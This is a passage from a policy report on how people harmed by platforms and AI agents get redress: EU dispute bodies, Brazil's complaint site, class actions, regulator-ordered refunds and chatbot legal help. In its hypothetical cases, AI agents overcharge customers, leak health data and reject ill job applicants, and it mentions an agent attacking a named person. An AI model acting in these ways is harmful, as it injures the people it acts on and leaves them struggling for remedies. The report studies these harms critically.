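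Appeals Centre Europe, a complaint body in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were eligible, meaning they were within its remit and contained enough information. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

That is still a tiny share of the people who disagree with a platform. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026, and that platforms reversed around 30% of them. The figures for internal complaints and outside disputes cover different periods, but only a few in every 10,000 disputes can have reached an outside body.

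Many users never learn that these bodies exist. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a joint paper by the dispute bodies, describes a platform that mentions them only after the user clicks on "Information for people in the EU". Another platform refers users only to customer support when it temporarily suspends their accounts.

### Winning without getting anything

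Appeals Centre Europe first asks the platform for the disputed post. If the platform hasn't sent it within 30 days, the centre can make a default decision in the user's favour without reviewing the case. Most of its decisions in the year to March 2026 were default decisions.

| What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The centre reviewed the post and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| The centre reviewed the post and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
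| The centre decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

The problem was worst for people who had lost their accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150. People whose disputes it could not review could get a decision in their favour and still be locked out.

Where the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People dispute the decisions that look mistaken, so this doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech and similar abuse brought over 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 reviewed cases and won 68% of them. Without those cases, the disagreement rate would be about 54%.

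*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found against the platform in 84.4% of the cases it concluded. That figure includes decisions it made because a platform had not supplied information. In cases with a full legal review, the rate was 72.1%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, but they also publish less flattering results.

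The outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta. The two companies may have had different kinds of cases, but a gap this large suggests that the effect of a non-binding decision depends largely on whether the company chooses to follow it.

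Platforms must deal with the bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. The user can go to court, perhaps using the decision as support. Platforms also have to publish the share of decisions they carry out, which gives regulators a reason to ask questions, but none of this restores an account. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

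Platforms sometimes fix the problem before an outside complaint body has to decide. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, after it passed the user's explanation to the platform. The rate was over half for one platform and around 2% for another. Australia's telecoms ombudsman gets similar results by sending complaints back to phone companies.

A remedy can come too late to help. ODS Network gives the example of a user who posted about a candidate on 25 November, before an election on 1 December. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December. When the user complained to a dispute body, the platform refused to take part because the restriction had ended. An AI company could use the same argument after its agent had shut someone out of a service for the week they needed it. Appeals Centre Europe, one such dispute body, takes 65 days on average, so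 even a cooperative platform would often correct such a mistake too late.

Article 21 could, however, help a victim like Scott Shambaugh, who may not know whose agent attacked them. If the attack was on a social media site in the EU, they could report the post and, if the platform refused to remove it, dispute that decision. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a body that opened on 8 September, accepts cases about illegal content, including deepfakes and breaches of privacy, so a harsh but lawful post would be outside its remit.

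### Should people pay to complain?

The EU based Article 21 partly on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, who recreated content moderation as a game. Players acting as platforms made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outside body. But in the game, the body's decisions were binding, and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won.

Lawmakers changed both features. They made decisions non-binding because of fears that private bodies would take over the work of courts, and they reduced the user's fee to an optional, nominal one. Competition between the bodies then removed the fee, because users who can choose between a free body and one that charges €10 will usually choose the free one. Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

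Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards bodies for handling more disputes rather than for handling them well. Their argument draws on their work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group whose members would pay for the extra disputes. Companies including Google, Meta and TikTok are behind the group's warning about inconsistency, abuse and rising costs, which MLex summarises in *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025).

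Their concern has some support, since User Rights turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received in 2025. But about half of those were outside the scope of Article 21, and a €10 fee would not help people understand what the article covers. It would also put off people with good complaints. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service avoids this by charging professional representatives but not people who complain for themselves.

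A more serious weakness is that bodies earn money from each dispute and complainants choose which body to use. This gives bodies a reason to be generous to users, just as some British schemes have a reason to be lenient with the firms that choose them. Regulators could check whether bodies favour users by sending the same disputes to several of them and comparing the decisions.

HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the whole process between April 2024 and July 2025 for its *Rights Without Reach* (2025). It reported posts it considered illegal, complained to the platforms when they refused to act, and then used the outside bodies. Even after all these steps, platforms removed only 57% of what it had reported, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* by Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament. The success rate of HateAid's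 complaints to the platforms fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. HateAid chose the posts and judged their legality itself, so the platforms may have been right about some of them.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study published on 13 November 2026, found that the system works but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation from platforms. The Commission has since begun evaluating the whole Digital Services Act (DSA) and aims to finish by November 2027, according to its 4 December announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

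### Brazil makes the answers public

Brazil's government launched the complaint site consumidor.gov.br in 2014. A customer posts a complaint about a participating company, which has ten days to reply. The customer can then say whether the company solved the problem and give it a score from one to five, but no one decides who is right. The site publishes the exchange, without the customer's personal details, and each company's results.

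Companies originally joined by choice and agreed to answer complaints. In 2020 the government made membership compulsory for some, including large digital platforms and companies that attract many complaints. People now file more than a million complaints a year. Anyone still unhappy can go to a local consumer protection office or a small claims court.

The site advertises that companies solve about 80% of complaints, but it counts a complaint as solved if the customer never rates the answer. Some of these customers will have got their money back and forgotten to leave a rating, while others will have given up. The satisfaction scores come only from customers who chose to respond. Surveying a random sample of those who didn't would show how far the 80% figure can be trusted.

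Public answers to complaints might work well for a fault like the one that overcharged Dana. A customer who found hundreds of similar complaints would learn that the £45 charge was not their mistake, and a regulator could see the pattern without waiting for anyone to report it. Public answers would help less with her rejected application, because the employer would not be her supplier and she might not want to discuss her illness on a public website.

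### Binding orders in India

India's Grievance Appellate Committees can make binding decisions, unlike the EU's dispute bodies. Since March 2023, users unhappy with how a platform handled a complaint about content or an account have been able to appeal to a committee online for free. They have 30 days to appeal, and the committee aims to decide within another 30. The platform must report publicly that it has complied with the decision.

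India's committees can make binding decisions, but people brought them only a few thousand appeals in their early years, in a country with hundreds of millions of internet users. Even when a body's decisions are binding, people won't appeal to it if they have never heard of it or if they stop after the platform's first refusal.

The central government appoints the committees' members, and critics fear that it could use the committees to pressure platforms over political speech. If similar committees heard complaints about AI agents, the government would have a conflict of interest whenever the agent belonged to one of its departments.

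### Plain questions in British Columbia

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, works mainly online. It hears most claims for up to C$5,000, disputes in apartment buildings and some disputes about car accidents.

People can begin with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire that doesn't ask for their name. It asks in everyday language what has happened and uses each answer to choose the next question. It then explains the relevant law and offers practical help, such as a template letter to the other side. If someone still wants to claim, it directs them to the right form. The two sides can then negotiate, with help from a case manager. If they can't agree, a tribunal member makes a decision that a court can enforce.

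Few people see their problems as legal, so a form that begins by asking which branch of law applies will lose or misdirect many people. Dana could answer "Did you agree to the new price?" without knowing that the question concerned consumer law.

There is little direct evidence that plain questions lead to more redress. Far more people use the Solution Explorer than file a claim. Many may have solved the problem with a letter, but others may have given up, and it is hard to tell them apart because the tool is anonymous. The tribunal's surveys of its users are generally favourable, but they leave out people who never filed a claim and those who chose not to answer.

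The EU tried something similar in 2019 by adding a short self-test to its dispute platform to help shoppers find the right route. By 2022, five times as many people were completing the test as were submitting a complaint. The share of complainants who had not first contacted the trader fell from 11% in 2016–2018 to 5% in 2020–2022. The test probably helped people avoid complaining too early, but it couldn't make a trader respond. The platform also let shoppers negotiate directly with traders, and only 1% of those who tried this came back to record a settlement.

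A better experiment would randomly assign people to answer plain questions or fill in a conventional form, then count how many in each group reached the right body and got a remedy.

Even an excellent questionnaire cannot extend a tribunal's powers. If Dana lived in British Columbia, she could claim for the overcharge there, but she would have to take the employer's discrimination to the province's human rights tribunal. She wouldn't need to know this before answering the questions, but she would still have to make two claims.

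The tribunal has also tested its powers against a foreign technology company. Since 2024 it has been able to order websites to remove intimate images shared without consent. In 2025 it ordered X, the social media company, to pay C$100,000 because X had blocked an image only for users in Canada. X challenged the order in court, where a company that resists a binding decision has to give a judge its reasons.

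### Australia's missing ombudsman

Australia has discussed an ombudsman for digital platforms since 2019, when its consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), recommended one after an inquiry into large platforms. The ACCC recommended one again in 2022. It was concerned about scams and about small businesses and individuals who could not get a platform to deal with a dispute.

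CHOICE's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a submission to the government from the country's main consumer group, argued that the ombudsman should also decide complaints about harm by AI. CHOICE's reasoning, which closely fits Dana's case, was that digital harms often fall under several branches of law, and that people would find it easier to identify a digital ombudsman than to work out whether they had a privacy, human rights or consumer complaint.

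CHOICE wanted the ombudsman to refer complaints elsewhere where appropriate. To keep people from giving up after repeated referrals, the ombudsman itself would have to forward the file and check that the next body had accepted it.

In December 2023 the government supported the idea in principle, but first asked platforms to improve their complaint handling voluntarily. Australia still had no such body in June 2025, six years after the first recommendation, when the ACCC again recommended an independent ombudsman in the final report of a later five-year inquiry.

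### Why did people use some and not others?

| Body | Can the firm prevent a review? | Is the result binding? | Time limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU dispute platform | Yes, by not replying | Depended on the dispute body | Case closed after 30 days without agreement | About 200 cases a year reached a dispute body |
| Article 21 bodies, EU | No, but it can withhold the content | No | Usually 90 days for a decision | More than 24,000 disputes in a year at one body |
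| consumidor.gov.br, Brazil | Nobody reviews the complaint | No | 10 days for the firm to answer | More than a million complaints a year |
| Grievance Appellate Committees, India | No | Yes | 30 days for a decision, as a target | A few thousand appeals in the early years |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | No | Yes | Varies | Thousands of claims a year |

The comparison between Brazil's platform and the EU's now-closed one is the most useful, because both were free websites that sent complaints to companies but had no power to decide them. Brazilian companies had agreed to answer within ten days, and their answers were visible to other customers. European traders only had to display a link to the platform and an email address, which fewer than 30% did, and other customers could not see when a trader ignored a complaint.

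Other differences may also matter. Brazil has one national consumer law and, for most people, one language, while the EU platform had to deal with many of each. Brazil's site also covers banks and phone companies, which generate huge numbers of complaints everywhere. Its success therefore doesn't prove that publicity alone would make a little-known AI company answer.

The power to make binding decisions seems to have little effect on how many people complain, since Brazil's site has no such power and India's committees have a lot of it. It matters more once someone has won. In British Columbia, a claimant whose opponent never replies can get a default decision and enforce it through a court. At Appeals Centre Europe, a user whose platform never replies also gets a default decision, but depends on the platform to act on it voluntarily.

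## How can many small losses be repaid when few people complain?

A complaint site helps only the people who use it, and most of the 200,000 customers whom Dana's job-search company overcharged would never complain. Suing for £30 costs about £60 up front, and even a free complaint may take an evening. Proving the fault might also require an expert to analyse the agent's log. If that cost £50,000, no single customer would pay for it, but split between all of them it would be 25p each.

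The company owes £6 million. How much it repays depends mostly on what customers have to do to get their money. The percentages here are illustrative:

| How customers get their £30 | Share repaid | Money returned | Money the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer has to complain | 2% | £120,000 | £5.88 million |
| Each customer has to fill in a claim form after a court case | 10% | £600,000 | £5.4 million |
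| The company refunds everyone automatically | Nearly all | Nearly £6 million | Almost nothing |

In the first row, the company could settle every complaint promptly and politely and still make a large profit from the fault.

### How many people fill in the form?

The best evidence comes from American class actions, in which one court case covers a large group of people with similar claims. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a Federal Trade Commission staff study, uses data on 149 settlements from seven companies that administer them. Where people had to file a claim, the median claims rate was 9%. The average was only 4% when settlements that notified more people were given more weight.

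On average, about 10% of people claimed after receiving a letter, usually with a claim form, compared with 6% after a postcard and 3% after an email. This doesn't prove that letters work better, because companies that send them may have closer relationships with their customers. An app company would almost certainly use email. Claims rates were higher when notices prominently used plain words such as "refund" or "cash", but not when payments were larger or forms were shorter.

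The FTC also showed people sample emails about a settlement. Only about 40% understood what they had to do to get a refund. Naming the class action in the subject line made the purpose clearer, but fewer people said they would open the email, perhaps because an unexpected offer of money from an unfamiliar lawsuit looks like a scam.

Claim rates in Britain vary widely. In 2023, 47% of eligible rail passengers, who knew their train had been late, claimed compensation for delays, according to the Law Gazette. Only about 0.5% of an estimated 1.4 million passengers claimed from a 2024 settlement over fares that had allegedly charged them twice for part of a journey. The valid claims averaged just under £30, almost exactly what Dana lost.

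People are much more likely to get their money when they don't have to apply for it. When the FTC wins a case and has a reliable list of customers, it posts them cheques, and 67% of recipients cash them. If it has to invite claims, 5% to 20% of potential claimants usually respond. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019) concludes that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible.

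| Observed rate | Share of people | The same share of Dana's £6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Train fares settlement, UK | 0.5% | About £31,000 |
| US settlements, notice by email | 3% | £180,000 |
| US settlements, weighted average | 4% | £240,000 |
| Rail delay compensation, UK | 47% | £2.8 million |
| FTC cheques sent without a claim form | 67% | £4 million |

### One court case for everyone

An opt-in collective action covers only people who sign up, while an opt-out action covers everyone who fits the court's definition of the group unless they choose to leave. Hardly anyone leaves (0.01% of the people notified in the American settlements did), so an opt-out action covers almost the whole group. But most members can still miss out on payment if they have to fill in a claim form at the end.

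In the train fares case, Justin Gutmann sued several train companies on behalf of passengers at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist British court. He alleged that the companies had made a cheaper kind of ticket too hard to find. One of them, Stagecoach South Western Trains, agreed to make up to £25 million available. Gutmann hoped that 10% to 20% of passengers would claim, but the tribunal heard of only 7,290 valid claims, worth £216,485 in total. Gutmann had run up costs of £18.8 million, or about £87 for every pound that passengers claimed.

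Because so few people came forward, Stagecoach had to pay only £10.2 million of the £25 million, as Arnold & Porter's *The CAT's Thinking on Settlement Fund Distribution* (2025) explains. About £3.8 million of that went to a legal charity, £4.48 million to the lawyers, £1.29 million to the firm that funded the case and £0.43 million to insurers.

Dana could not use this procedure anyway. The Department for Business and Trade explains that, in Britain, opt-out claims of this kind are available only for breaches of competition law. Her lawyers would have to argue that the job-search company had abused a dominant position, and that argument would have no hope of succeeding if the company has plenty of rivals.

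Another route in England and Wales is a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the "same interest". According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Law Commission considering a new consumer class actions regime*, courts have interpreted "same interest" strictly, which has held back attempts to use these actions for opt-out claims. The overcharged customers might pass the test, since they each lost £30 in the same way, but they would still need someone to pay for the case. The government has asked the Law Commission to consider whether consumers should have their own class action. The first round of responses closed on 30 October 2026.

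### Europe's collective actions

The EU's Representative Actions Directive has applied since June 2023. It requires every member state to let approved consumer organisations or public bodies sue a company on behalf of consumers, to stop a practice and to obtain redress. It covers breaches of dozens of EU laws, including those on consumer rights, data protection and AI. If the case succeeds, consumers can benefit without bringing their own.

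Each country decides whether its residents have to opt in. Germany requires them to register, while the Netherlands normally includes them unless they opt out. People who live outside the country where the case is brought always have to opt in. A fault in an app used across Europe could therefore lead to repayment for most victims in one country and a small minority in another.

Few cases brought under the directive led to payments in its first two years. An older German procedure is a better guide to what an opt-in action can achieve. In 2020 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to €830 million to about 260,000 diesel car owners who had registered for a case brought by the federation of German consumer organisations. Each owner was due between €1,350 and €6,257, which made registering well worth the effort, but few people would register for €35.

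### Why are privacy claims so hard to group?

A billing error can overcharge every customer by the same amount, but a privacy breach affects people differently. If the job-search agent sent out thousands of health histories, one might mention hay fever and another HIV.

The leading British case is *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, alleged that Google had secretly tracked more than four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012 by getting round a privacy setting in Apple's browser. He brought a representative action and suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. To avoid examining millions of individual cases, he claimed only for the loss of control over their data, which he said every user had suffered.

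The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 provided compensation for financial loss or distress, but not for the breach alone. A court would also have to know how Google had used each person's data, because tracking someone briefly is less serious than tracking them for months. Lloyd had limited the claim to what all the users had in common, which was too little to justify any damages.

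The judges suggested an alternative in which a representative would first obtain a ruling that the company had broken the law, and people could then claim compensation individually. But the first stage would bring in no money, so a commercial funder would have little reason to support it.

Later claimants tried other branches of law. Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI company, DeepMind, for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had shared with DeepMind. Courts can award damages for loss of control over such information, but the Court of Appeal rejected the case in December 2024, again because the patients' circumstances differed too much. Earlier that year, the Competition Appeal Tribunal allowed an opt-out claim on behalf of Facebook users to proceed. It alleges that Meta abused its dominance by demanding too much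 of their data, an argument that would not work against a small company.

People who sue in their own names have had more success. In 2025 the Court of Appeal revived claims by hundreds of police officers whose pension statements went to the wrong addresses. It held that data protection claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. But each officer had to join the case and would have to show that the fear was reasonable.

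### Who gets the money?

Critics of collective actions say they mainly benefit lawyers and funders. They can point to the largest British example, in which Walter Merricks sued Mastercard on behalf of some 44 million people, alleging that its fees had raised prices in shops. The claim was originally worth about £14 billion, but the two sides settled for £200 million in 2024, the Law Gazette reports. Split equally, that would have been about £4.50 each, and Monckton Chambers (2026) notes expert evidence that very few people would have claimed it.

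The Competition Appeal Tribunal set aside at least £100 million of the Mastercard settlement for consumers, who will get about £23 each if a tenth of them claim. Innsworth, which funded the case, had invested £46 million and wanted £179 million from the settlement. In July 2026 the tribunal ordered a payment of £62.56 million plus interest to Innsworth (*Walter Hugh Merricks CBE v Mastercard Incorporated and Others*, 2026). The tribunal had called the result "very far from a success" for the group, according to Legal Futures' *Merricks and funder settle with consumers set for Mastercard money*.

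Funders reply that there would have been no case without them, and that they lose everything they put in if it fails. That risk is real, since a later judgment went against retailers making related claims, and Monckton Chambers points out that Innsworth might have lost its whole investment if Merricks had not already settled. The CMA adds that private claims can strengthen deterrence. But deterrence alone can't justify a case that repays hardly anyone, because a company is equally deterred whether its money goes to customers, lawyers or the Treasury, and a fine is a cheaper way to send it to the Treasury.

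Collective actions can also pressure companies to settle weak claims. Stagecoach settled the fares claim, but in October 2025 the tribunal dismissed it against the remaining train companies because they had not abused their position, as the legal briefing *Gutmann v First MTR* explains. Stagecoach may have paid millions over lawful conduct. It chose to settle, but defending a case of that size is expensive even for a company that expects to win.

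Settlement terms can make the problem worse. Under Stagecoach's deal, Gutmann's side could recover more of its costs from the settlement fund if passengers claimed less than £10.2 million (Legal Futures, *Train case lawyers will be paid more if fewer people claim damages*). The tribunal decides the final split, but it would be better to pay lawyers according to how much money reaches the group.

In July 2026 the British government proposed a stricter test for opt-out competition claims. Mayer Brown's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) explains that a claim would need sufficient prospects of success and would have to pass a cost-benefit analysis. The rules now forbid lawyers from taking a percentage of the damages, but the proposal would allow it with a cap and a judge's approval. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Swifter, Simpler, Stricter?* (2026) discusses the aim of stopping claims that would return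 negligible sums to each person.

That aim makes sense if repaying people means finding 44 million shoppers. It would be a mistake to apply it to a company that has everyone's card details, because repayment might then cost so little that even £3 each is worth returning.

### When a regulator orders repayment

A regulator can sometimes set up a redress scheme, which assesses and pays a whole group of harmed people. The largest current example in Britain concerns car loans. Courts found that lenders had broken the law by not telling customers important facts about their arrangements with car dealers, such as commission. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) confirmed a compensation scheme covering about 12.1 million agreements made between 2007 and 2024, with an average payment of £829.

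Under the FCA (2026) scheme, a lender checks its own records for certain unfair arrangements, such as those that let the dealer raise the customer's interest rate to earn more commission. The lender calculates compensation with a formula, so customers don't have to prove what a fairer loan would have cost. For most loans since April 2014, the formula assumes that the fair rate was 17% lower than the rate charged, which would be 8.3% for someone who paid 10%. Most customers receive the average of that estimated loss and the commission, plus interest, although a cap reduces about a third of these payments.

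If the lender's records suggest that it owes money to people who have not complained, it must contact them, and they must reply within six months. The FCA forecasts that 75% of eligible customers will take part. That would be far above the usual rates for court settlements, but it would still leave about £2.5 billion of the £10 billion owed unpaid. Automatic payment would be harder here than in Dana's case because a lender may have no current bank details for someone who bought a car in 2007.

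The FCA estimates that lenders will spend £1.6 billion on running the scheme. If 75% of customers take part, that is about £176 for each agreement repaid, compared with the £1,174 that the Financial Ombudsman Service spends on an average case. The FCA also thinks that dealing with the complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion more. But £176 is still nearly six times Dana's £30 loss, and repaying a loss that small requires something much simpler than a scheme with several eligibility tests.

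Nobody has been paid under the scheme yet, because three lenders and the campaign group Consumer Voice have challenged it. In July the Upper Tribunal, which is hearing the challenge, suspended the duty to calculate and pay compensation. The lenders accuse the FCA of "working backwards" from a conclusion that the commission arrangements were harmful, according to FStech's *Lenders accuse FCA of working backwards on £9.1bn redress scheme*. Consumer Voice says the scheme could underpay drivers by several hundred pounds per claim, according to Financial Reporter's *Compensation under FCA's redress scheme could be 'delayed until 2028 or beyond'*.

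In November, the FCA found that it had misclassified some of the loans behind the 17% figure. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) reports that the correction would probably change average payments by less than £10. The hearing is due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. If the scheme survives without an appeal, payments should begin that year. If not, a revised scheme could delay payments until 2028 or later, or the FCA may tell lenders to handle complaints individually, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*.

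A formula means that millions of people don't have to prove their losses, but both sides can dispute it, which causes delay. The delay helps claims firms, which may take more than 30% of a customer's compensation, or about £250 of an average payment, for making a complaint that the customer could make for free.

### Refunds without a form

The simplest way to avoid low claims rates is to pay people without asking them to claim. The company uses its records to identify everyone affected, calculates what each person lost and returns the money. In 21 of the 149 American settlements, everyone received compensation this way.

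A recent case closely resembles Dana's overcharge. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC, which had accused it of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The settlement included $1.5 billion for refunds. Amazon had to send up to $51 automatically to customers who had joined through certain sign-up pages and barely used the service. These were the customers whose records gave the strongest sign that they had not wanted Prime. Others, whose records were less clear, could claim using a form.

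Automatic refunds work when the company knows who lost money, how much they lost and how to pay them. In the Mastercard case, the first two were unknown because no one has a record of how much extra each shopper paid for groceries. Dana's company would know all three. It could return £30 to the card it had charged, without asking for bank details. In a poll reported by the Law Gazette, only 23% of people were happy to give their bank details to receive a settlement.

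Some refunds would fail because customers had changed cards or closed their accounts. Even if a tenth failed, the other customers would get back £5.4 million. The company should not keep the rest, because it would then profit from poor records. It could try to pay those customers another way, then give any money left to a consumer charity.

The company might object that some customers had wanted the £45 plan. If 5,000 of them had, refunding them by mistake would cost £150,000, probably less than collecting and checking 200,000 forms. This approach would be harder to justify for payments of £5,000 each, because mistakes would cost much more and people would have a stronger reason to claim.

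A company could do all this voluntarily, but it has little financial reason to if it expects only 2% of its customers to complain. An outside body usually has to insist. Australia's financial ombudsman has done this under its duty to pursue systemic issues, and courts and settlements eventually forced the Australian government to repay Robodebt's victims.

### Paying for injuries without finding fault

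Injuries need a different approach, because the losses are larger and vary much more. One option is a no-fault fund, which pays injured people whether or not anyone was to blame. New Zealand has had one for almost all accidental injuries since 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body, pays towards treatment and rehabilitation and replaces up to 80% of lost earnings. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners provide much of the money, and taxes cover people without jobs. The corporation accepts roughly two million claims a year in a country of about five million people.

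Dana would have a much easier time under this system. A doctor would help her file a claim, and she would never need the agent's log. She would get treatment even if the supervisor, the employer and the job-search company all blamed one another. She could also get help if nobody had been careless. Such cases may be common with AI agents, since a mistake can surprise even a developer that tested its product properly.

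In return, New Zealanders give up the right to sue for compensation for injuries that the scheme covers. They can still seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, but courts rarely award them. The scheme does not fully compensate people for pain or lost income. Its weekly payments replace earnings, so if Dana had been out of work, she might have received treatment but no income. The scheme also excludes most illnesses and most purely psychological harm. It would not help with her overcharge, her privacy or her rejection.

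The main worry is that companies will take less care if they can't be sued. New Zealand has a higher rate of workplace deaths than Britain, but this is weak evidence because a larger share of its people work in dangerous jobs such as forestry and farming. American studies conflict on whether no-fault car insurance leads to more fatal crashes. The effect could be larger for an AI company, which might never learn about an injury if the victim deals only with a fund, and would then leave the fault in its agent.

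The fund could limit this problem by charging higher levies to companies whose products injure more people, as New Zealand does with some employers, or by recovering its costs from a company that was clearly negligent. It could also report patterns of injuries to a regulator. All of these measures require someone to record that an AI agent played a part, which brings back some of the investigation that a no-fault fund is meant to avoid. The fund could at least investigate after paying Dana, and look at many cases together.

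### Which method suits each of Dana's losses?

An automatic refund is the best remedy for the overcharge. The CMA can already order one, so Britain does not need a new kind of lawsuit for a simple billing error. But the CMA would have to notice the problem and decide that £6 million is worth an investigation. If it did nothing, a consumer class action would be a useful backup, provided the court required payment without a claim form.

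Dana would benefit most from an order making everyone who received her health history delete it. The Information Commissioner's Office could act for all the affected customers at once, but it can't award compensation. An opt-in action would suit people who could prove distress or financial loss. A redress scheme could instead pay fixed amounts based on how sensitive the information was, and let people claim more if they proved a larger loss. However, Parliament would have to create the power to order such a scheme.

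The job rejection needs both group and individual decisions. Evidence that the screening agent marks down people with illnesses would help every rejected applicant, so it makes sense to gather it once. But a tribunal could not assume that all of them would have got the job. The employer should therefore have people review all the affected applications, and those who want compensation should bring individual claims that rely on the shared evidence. An opt-in action is a poor way to find these applicants, because many would not know that software had assessed them.

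Dana should pursue her injury claim individually, probably with a lawyer. A no-fault fund would be quicker and would spare her from arguing over whose mistake it was, but Britain has no general fund for accidents like hers. A fund only for injuries caused by AI agents would be hard to justify, because she would have to prove that an agent caused the accident before she could claim from it.

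## Do AI chatbots help people complain, or overload the bodies that hear them?

Most people who lose £30 don't complain, partly because it can take an evening to work out where to write and what to say. A chatbot can work out both in a minute. If many people start using one, complaint bodies will hear from far more than the small minority of harmed people who have complained until now.

### Who asks a chatbot about a dispute?

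The first large study of how the British public uses chatbots for legal help comes from JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and used quotas to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity.

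Of these people, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although younger people had no more disputes than older people. People who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with technology than most, so the share in the whole population may have been lower.

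Seventy-seven of the 233 shared their conversations. They most often asked about their rights and options, in disputes over things like faulty goods, tenancy deposits and dismissal. Many wanted help with writing, from softening a draft's tone to producing a whole complaint. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax, asked for "a script for me to say on the phone". Another pasted in an email from their lawyer and wanted it in "normal person language". Some were frightened of going to court or losing their job and wanted reassurance.

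Only 6% of the chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users averaged 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9%, against 44.6% of non-users) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. The survey doesn't show whether the chatbot replaced a solicitor or whether these people could never have afforded one.

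Women, older people and people without jobs used chatbots less. JUSTICE worries that the gap in access to justice may be widening for them.

The study can't show that chatbots lead to better outcomes. The researchers have not yet assessed whether the replies were accurate, whether people acted on them or how the disputes ended. People also chose which conversations to share, and two-thirds shared none. Chatbot users consulted twice as many sources as non-users, so even if they had won more often, the reason might be that they were more determined. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews, which should show how people used the advice but not how they would have done without it.

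### From a plain account to the right complaint

Only about one person in ten describes their problem as legal, but people can get help from a chatbot without describing it that way. Dana could type, "I got turned down for a job in the middle of the night and I think they knew I was ill." A good chatbot would recognise possible discrimination and an automated decision. It could tell her to ask the employer for her data and a human review of the decision, warn her that she may have only three months to contact Acas, and draft the letters.

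A chatbot may suggest that someone complain when they only wanted an explanation. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) gives the example of one asking, "Would you like me to draft a complaint about this?"

But a chatbot starts from what the user says. If Dana blamed her injury on a careless supervisor, the chatbot would have no reason to mention the job-search company unless it asked who had arranged the shift.

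AI can also be confidently wrong. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner warns in *Using AI to contact us* that AI is often wrong about what a complaint can achieve, and points out that the Office can't force an organisation to pay anyone. FSCL, a New Zealand financial dispute scheme, finds that AI confuses overseas law with New Zealand's. A mistake like that could lead Dana to miss the deadline for her discrimination claim, because an American worker has at least 180 days to complain and she may have half that.

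New Zealand's insurance ombudsman says wrong answers from chatbots are creating unrealistic expectations (Lucas, 2026, *IFSO warns consumers to verify AI-generated complaint advice*). Someone told by a chatbot to expect thousands of dollars may turn down a fair offer of hundreds. Upset people may be at particular risk. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (JUSTICE, 2026) refers to evidence that friendly chatbots are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers.

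However, complaint bodies notice bad complaints written with AI more easily than good ones, because a good one looks like any other clear letter, while a bad one may cite a law that doesn't exist.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The most dramatic figures come from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints to financial companies. These are the totals in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) :

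| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

The CFPB links the recent increases to large language models and AI agents, which it says "empower bad actors to flood the system". But it doesn't say how many complaints involved AI, and the total had nearly tripled by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Complaints about credit reports made up 88% of the 2025 total. Some came from businesses that try to raise people's credit scores by disputing accurate information, a practice the CFPB also blames for the increases, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

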